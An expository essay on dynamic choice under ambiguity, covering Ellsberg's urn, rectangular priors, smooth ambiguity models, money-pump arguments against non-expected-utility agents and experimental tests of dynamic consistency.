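Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of this caution in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds.

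The natural set of priors fixes the chance of red at 1/3 and lets the chance of black range from 0 to 2/3. Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it has to choose a bet. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) work through this case in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*. With linear utility and a prize of 10, the bets have the following values.

| Bet | Natural set, at the start | Natural set, if the ball is not yellow | Smallest rectangular set, at the start |
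|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 0 | 0 |

With the natural set, the agent plans to bet on "black or yellow". If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 (if there are no yellow balls) to 1 (if there are no black ones), so the agent switches to "red or yellow". Both bets pay 10 if the ball is yellow, so the agent abandons its plan in the only case where the choice matters.

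The natural set isn't rectangular, because the known proportion of red balls, one third, links the two stages. As the number of black balls rises, the chance that the ball is not yellow rises and the chance that a non-yellow ball is red falls, so that the two chances always multiply to 1/3. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the natural one, each chance varies independently from 1/3 to 1, so the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and keeps to its plan, but it discards the one proportion it knew and loses the usual Ellsberg preference.

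No other set of priors would allow the Ellsberg preferences here. The agent may learn that the ball is not yellow, so consequentialism and dynamic consistency require the agent's preferences to satisfy the sure-thing principle for that event. Ellsberg's two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on a yellow ball, yet people's choices switch between the pairs, which violates the principle. If the agent will instead learn first whether the ball is red, the natural set of priors is already rectangular and allows the Ellsberg preferences.

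The table also shows that, with the rectangular set, the agent values a bet on red at 1.11 and a bet on "black or yellow" at 0, so it prefers a one-in-three chance of the prize to a two-in-three chance. Bastianello and colleagues treat each prior as the opinion of an expert. All the original experts agree that "black or yellow" is the better bet, but the rectangular set adds imaginary experts, including one who is certain that the ball is red. The paper defends the new ranking as a response to the extra ambiguity that the information creates. This defense is hard to accept, because the prospect of learning whether the ball is yellow does not change the urn.

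With a narrower range of priors, the model avoids this result but still loses the Ellsberg preference. Epstein and Schneider let the chance of black range only from 1/6 to 1/2. The smallest rectangular set containing these priors puts the chance of red between 1/5 and 5/9, so red is worth 2 and "black or yellow" is worth 4.44. But "red or yellow" is worth 5, so the agent still prefers it to "black or yellow".

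Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example. They distinguish the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. That set also reflects the agent's reasoning backward through the tree. On that view, the agent still knows that a third of the balls are red but chooses as though it had forgotten.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, would require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. Experimental evidence gives some support to relaxing at least one condition. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), subjects chose between bets on a variation of Ellsberg's urn before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, while most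 ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one.

### Other models of ambiguity

Some similar models lack the flexibility of multiple priors. In the robust control approach of Hansen and Sargent, the agent considers every probability distribution within a certain distance of a reference model. Epstein and Schneider point out that such a set is not rectangular, because the limit applies to the distribution as a whole, and a large departure from the reference model at one node leaves less room for departures elsewhere. The approach satisfies only a weaker form of dynamic consistency, in which the plan that was best at the start stays best but the agent's other rankings may change.

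The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, does not focus on the worst prior. The agent assigns a weight π(μ) to each prior μ, applies an increasing function φ to the expected utility under that prior, and takes the weighted average:

V(f) = Σ π(μ) φ(expected utility of f under μ).

A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that, under some technical conditions, such an agent can satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency in a fixed two-stage tree if there is no ambiguity in one of the two stages. Otherwise, φ must be exponential and the agent's beliefs must satisfy a special condition. An exponential φ means that adding the same amount of utility in every state never changes the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

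That condition is almost the reverse of rectangularity. When warm weather is more likely, ambiguity about the warm-weather crowd has a larger effect on the value of the whole act, and an agent with an exponential φ responds more cautiously. To keep its ranking of warm-weather prospects the same, the agent must then be less uncertain about the crowd. In an example from Savochkin and colleagues, adapted to the vendor, if the chance of warm weather is 1/3, the chance of a big crowd is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal weight. If the chance of warm weather is 2/3, half the weight moves to a 1/2 chance of a big crowd. Independent beliefs about the two stages, as in a rectangular set, would not work if both stages were ambiguous.

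An agent can still fold back with the smooth model by using the recursive version that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2009. This version satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency. But a single-stage smooth model can reproduce its valuations only in the cases that Savochkin and colleagues identify, so in other cases the recursive version violates sequential consistency.

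## What the results do to money-pump arguments for expected utility

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave it worse off than if it had not traded. Defenders of expected utility use money pumps to argue that violating it is irrational. Such a series is easy to construct for the agent that reverses its plan in the 3000/4000 tree.

### A pump on the 3000/4000 tree

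The agent starts with the plan to take the 3000 if it reaches the choice node. It values this plan at 900 and the plan to gamble at 1040, so it pays a dealer 50 to switch. The first draw then ends the problem three times out of four, leaving the agent with a loss of 50. Otherwise the agent reaches the choice node, where it values the gamble at only 2400, so it pays another 50 to switch back to taking the 3000. It ends with 2900 or −50, instead of the 3000 or 0 it would have had without trading.

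This agent is myopic because it judges each trade without considering what it will do next. Other agents could use the same weights and avoid the loss.

| Agent | Offer to switch to the gamble | Offer to switch back | If the first draw fails | If the first draw succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Accepts | Accepts | −50 | 2900 |
| Sophisticated (foresees its later choices) | Declines | None | 0 | 3000 |
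| Resolute (keeps to its plan) | Accepts | Declines | −50 | 3950 or −50 |
| Folds back without reduction | Declines | None | 0 | 3000 |

A critic who uses a money pump to argue for expected utility has to find fault with every agent in the table. To fault the sophisticated agent, the critic has to assume that it is irrational to follow a plan when another available plan would pay more whatever happens. Consequentialism rules out the resolute agent, and reduction rules out the agent that folds back. The critic also has to assume that preferences are complete and transitive.

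### Foreseeing the switch

The sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed. It sees that the first trade would lead to a 25% chance of 2900 and a loss of 50 otherwise. That gamble is worth 835 to it, so it refuses the trade and keeps the plan worth 900.

But suppose the dealer offers to bind the agent to the gamble for a fee of 100. The agent values the gamble at 940 after the fee, so it accepts and ends with 3900 or −100. If it had planned to gamble and done so without the dealer's help, it would have had 4000 or 0. Its plan is therefore dominated, meaning that another plan in the tree pays more whatever happens. This isn't strictly a money pump, because the agent would sometimes have done worse by not trading.

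*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) gives an example in which nobody sells commitment. It uses a fair coin and Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow. The agent uses Choquet expected utility and is cautious about black and yellow. It can take a bet that pays 1 for certain, plus 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the 100 is one third whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the bet is worth 34.3.

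The agent can also wait for the coin to land and then choose a colour. A bet on red pays 100 if it wins. After heads the agent can bet on black instead, and after tails on yellow. Either of these bets pays 100 if it wins, plus 2 whether or not it wins. If the agent chose black after heads and yellow after tails, it would win in exactly the same cases as with the first bet and always have 1 more. But it foresees that black and yellow will be ambiguous bets once the coin has landed, and that it will choose red, which is worth only 33.3. It therefore takes the first bet, which is dominated.

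A defender can reply that the better plan was never open, since the agent knew it would not follow that plan. Siniscalchi (2011) develops this view in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, where the agent picks the best plan among those it will follow. Earlier writers had described such an agent as a series of selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi instead derives the same behaviour from axioms about how a single agent ranks whole decision trees at the start.

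The theory has to handle ties carefully. Suppose the choice node offers the gamble or 2400 for sure. The agent is indifferent there, so it can stick with the gamble it preferred at the start, and the tree is worth 1040. If the sure amount rises to 2401, the agent will take it, and the tree is worth only about 720. Adding 1 to a later option therefore lowers the tree's value by about 320. One could avoid this jump by requiring the agent to treat options as interchangeable at the start whenever it will be indifferent between them later, but Siniscalchi proves that, under mild conditions, this requirement restores the sure-thing principle.

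Ties are also central to Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), which rejects Hammond's derivation of expected utility and argues from sure losses over time instead. For readers who do not think sure losses matter, Steele reconstructs an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld against theories that drop independence. That argument depends mainly on how to model an agent's future choices between branches when the agent is indifferent between them. The jump from 1040 to 720 is arguably a more serious problem for the sophisticated agent than the pump, since it involves neither a dealer nor a fee.

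### Keeping to the plan

The resolute agent buys the gamble for 50 and refuses to switch back. McClennen, who named this way of choosing, describes it as cooperation between the agent's present self and its later selves. Mark Machina defended similar behaviour in 1989 by rejecting consequentialism. On Machina's view, the 75% risk the agent has already run still affects its preferences at the choice node, so it actually prefers the gamble there. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with a pump. It excludes both approaches by assuming that the rationality of a choice depends only on the part of the tree the agent can still reach.

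That assumption isn't always compelling. Bradley and Stefánsson consider someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two people will get an indivisible good. If the first person wins, the fair thing is to give them the good. A second toss would raise the other person's overall chance to three quarters. The past matters here because the toss gave each person a fair chance, and going back on the result would take that away. In the 3000/4000 tree, however, surviving the first draw gives the agent no such reason to turn down a certain 3000, and Bradley and Stefánsson do not recommend resolute choice in cases of this kind.

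Jaffray asks why a later self would obey an earlier one, and suggests that the selves might cooperate because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. They could also make a weaker commitment, in which each self makes only choices that belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops money pumps, though the choices can still together form a dominated plan.

A different objection is that resolute choice works too well. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) examines Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rank-dependent theory she offers as a standard of rational choice. The test case is a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who refused an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Suppose his utility is linear in money and he weights outcomes by squaring the probability of getting at least a given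 amount. One bet is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, but a hundred together are worth 4004.56, not far below their expected value of 5000.

If the hundred bets come one at a time, a sophisticated agent refuses each one, and would pay up to 4004.56 to bind itself to accept them all. A resolute agent accepts them all without binding itself. But people face small risks throughout their lives, and a resolute agent that plans for all of them together will choose almost as if it maximized expected utility. Thoma concludes that the theory then offers no real alternative to expected utility for small stakes. If the agent may instead plan for any period it likes, the theory permits almost any choice.

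Thoma extends the challenge to every theory that tries to accommodate the colleague's preferences. The multiple priors model need not accommodate them. An agent with linear utility might think the chance of winning each bet could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever happened on the others. It would value one bet at 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10 and a hundred at −1000. Repetition doesn't reduce its caution, so Thoma's argument doesn't apply to this agent, but the model doesn't explain the colleague's choice either.

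### Folding back without reduction

The agent that folds back never wants to switch, since it values the two-stage gamble at 720. But it values a single draw with the same odds at 1040, so it would pay up to 320 more for the single draw.

A dealer can profit from this. Suppose the agent holds the two-stage gamble, and the dealer offers, for 300, to keep the result of the first draw secret until after the second. The agent accepts and ends with 3700 or −300 instead of 4000 or 0. The draws are the same either way, so the agent is certain to lose 300 in money by accepting. But the dealer can't repeat the sale at a profit, because the dealer would first have to pay the agent 320 to accept the announcements again. If the agent cares about when it hears the results, it has paid for something it wanted.

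Bradley and Stefánsson defend this agent. Someone who values eliminating risk should plan to take the 3000, because certainty will be available when they choose. A single draw offers no certainty, so the same person can reasonably prefer the larger prize there. Dillenberger's *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (2009) gives the example of an anxious student who would rather wait for an exam grade than hear the mark for each question separately.

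Dillenberger also proves that, for agents who fold back, always preferring one-shot resolution is equivalent to a condition on ordinary lotteries. Under this condition, if the agent prefers a lottery to a sure amount, mixing both with the same third lottery does not reverse the preference. This permits the common ratio pattern, in which the agent prefers the sure amount but switches to the lottery when mixing makes that amount uncertain. It does not permit the opposite switch.

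Rank-dependent agents can't meet the condition in every case unless they maximize expected utility. With the squared weights from Thoma's example, an even chance of 2000, followed by another even chance if the first fails, is worth 875 in stages and 1125 in one draw. But a gamble adapted from Dillenberger, which gives either 1000 for sure or a 71% chance of 2000, with equal probability, is worth 1000 in stages and only about 854 in one draw. The same agent would therefore pay to learn the result all at once in the first case and in stages in the second. This seems to be a by-product of the weights rather than an attitude to waiting or suspense.

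The amounts can also become very large. With the weights from the 3000/4000 example, a prize of 4000 that requires seven successes in a row, each with an 80% chance, is worth 0.6⁷ × 4000 = 112. A single draw with the same overall chance, about 21%, is worth at least 1040. The agent would therefore pay more than 900 to learn the outcome all at once, although the gamble's expected value is only 839. Dillenberger shows that, in a model based on aversion to disappointment, splitting a lottery into enough stages can bring its value arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize.

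### Trades that follow the tree

All these losses arise when a trade changes what the agent learns before the outcome, or when the agent would break its plan. If the order of events is fixed and the agent is dynamically consistent, no money pump can work, even if the agent is myopic.

Suppose an agent holds an act and a dealer offers it trades at different nodes. At the start, the agent accepts a trade only if it prefers the new act. At a later node, where the agent has learned that event E occurred, the new act differs from the old one only inside E. By dynamic consistency, if the agent prefers the new act at that node, it also preferred that act at the start. Each trade therefore moves the agent to an act it ranked higher at the start, and so does the whole series. As long as the agent always prefers an act that pays more in every state, it can't finish with one that pays less in every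 state than the act it began with.

The agent that folds back is protected in this way if it also values single-draw offers by the order of events in the tree. A multiple priors agent with a rectangular set of priors is also protected. This gives a precise sense to the conclusion in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* that nonexpected utility can be consistent in dynamic choice. The proof does not mention sequential consistency. An agent that uses rank-dependent weights at every stage violates that condition, but no pump that follows the tree can exploit the violation to make the agent lose money, so any objection to the violation must rest on something else.

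Sarin and Wakker wrote that a decision maker might break any of the principles in particular situations, but they did not conclude that agents should give up the other conditions in general. A year later, Wakker went further and gave his personal opinion that all the dynamic principles that imply expected utility are "normatively imperative" (quoted in Hill 2020, *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*).

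### Paying not to know

A dealer who can't run a money pump along a fixed tree might instead sell the agent information, or charge to withhold it. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads to some situation in which the agent prefers not to learn something before it chooses. In the 3000/4000 example, an agent that must choose before the first draw takes the 20% chance of 4000, worth 1040. If it will learn the result of the first draw before choosing, it foresees taking the 3000, and its position is worth 900, so it would pay up to 140 not to learn the result.

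Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that this argument also addresses a setting in which reduction holds. Critics of ambiguity aversion, including Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein in 2009, have likewise objected that models without known probabilities lead people to avoid information. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this objection begs the question, because if it is reasonable to care about facing known chances, it is also reasonable to avoid news that would make them unknown.

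Siniscalchi explains the refusal as a trade-off between information and commitment. In one example, a multiple priors agent bets on which of two outcomes will occur, for a prize of 100. Before betting, it can see a signal that is right 90% of the time under every prior. The bet is worth 5 without the signal, and would be worth 90 if the agent could commit to following the signal.

Without commitment, the signal is worth only 10, because the agent will bet against it. Once the signal arrives, one of the extreme priors makes the outcome it indicates impossible, while the other outcome always keeps some chance. The agent still gains from the signal here, but in other examples the agent would pay to avoid one. The trade-off makes the behaviour understandable, but betting against a signal the agent knows to be 90% reliable makes the model less appealing.

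Hill rejects the premise that such agents are inconsistent. Dynamic consistency concerns plans, so it should apply to the possibilities the agent plans for, which may differ from the theorist's tree. Suppose an agent in Ellsberg's problem thinks it might learn whether the ball is yellow but might also learn nothing. It prefers "red or yellow" if it learns that the ball is not yellow, and "black or yellow" if it learns nothing. An initial preference for "black or yellow" matches its preference when it learns nothing, so it breaks no plan.

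This reply is weaker against a dealer, because the dealer can tell the agent what it will learn. Hill proves that if the agent expects to learn exactly which event in a given list has occurred, dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set of priors. This requirement rules out the Ellsberg preferences when the agent will learn only whether the ball is yellow. On Hill's account, the agent's beliefs can therefore depend on whether it accepts an offer of information, and it refuses only if accepting would mean losing other information.

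However, the condition for never refusing information is demanding. The agent's set of priors after accepting must lie inside the set it would have had after declining. Suppose the agent would otherwise learn nothing and has the natural priors for the urn, with the chance of red fixed at one third. The only rectangular sets inside that set contain a single prior, so the agent must become an expected utility maximizer to never refuse the information. Otherwise it will sometimes refuse, and it is hard to say what other information it is protecting, since it expected none.

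### Complete preferences

In debates about whether advanced artificial agents will maximize expected utility, Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the premise that preferences must be complete. An agent with incomplete preferences neither ranks some pairs of options nor regards them as equally good. Thornley argues that such an agent can avoid dominated plans by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. That rule depends on earlier parts of the tree, so it also conflicts with consequentialism.

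### Which condition people break

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 157 people in Rotterdam with a bag of 200 numbered cards. Among the odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion, and the even cards had the same mix. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and another if it was even, for a prize of €10. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again.

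Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones gives a known chance of 67 in 200, slightly better than the 66 in 200 from always betting on red. But once the subject knows the card is odd, blue is an ambiguous bet. A subject who then switches to red violates dynamic consistency. To test consequentialism, the experimenters compared the final choice with one made from a similar bag without an earlier stage.

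Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Nineteen violated neither, but 18 of them bet on red throughout and so accepted slightly worse odds from the start. Among the 22 who began with a blue and yellow combination, 17 switched to red. Subjects did not know they would choose a second time, so the experiment does not show whether they would have planned around the switch if they had foreseen it. The stakes were also small, as the bets differed in value by about five cents.
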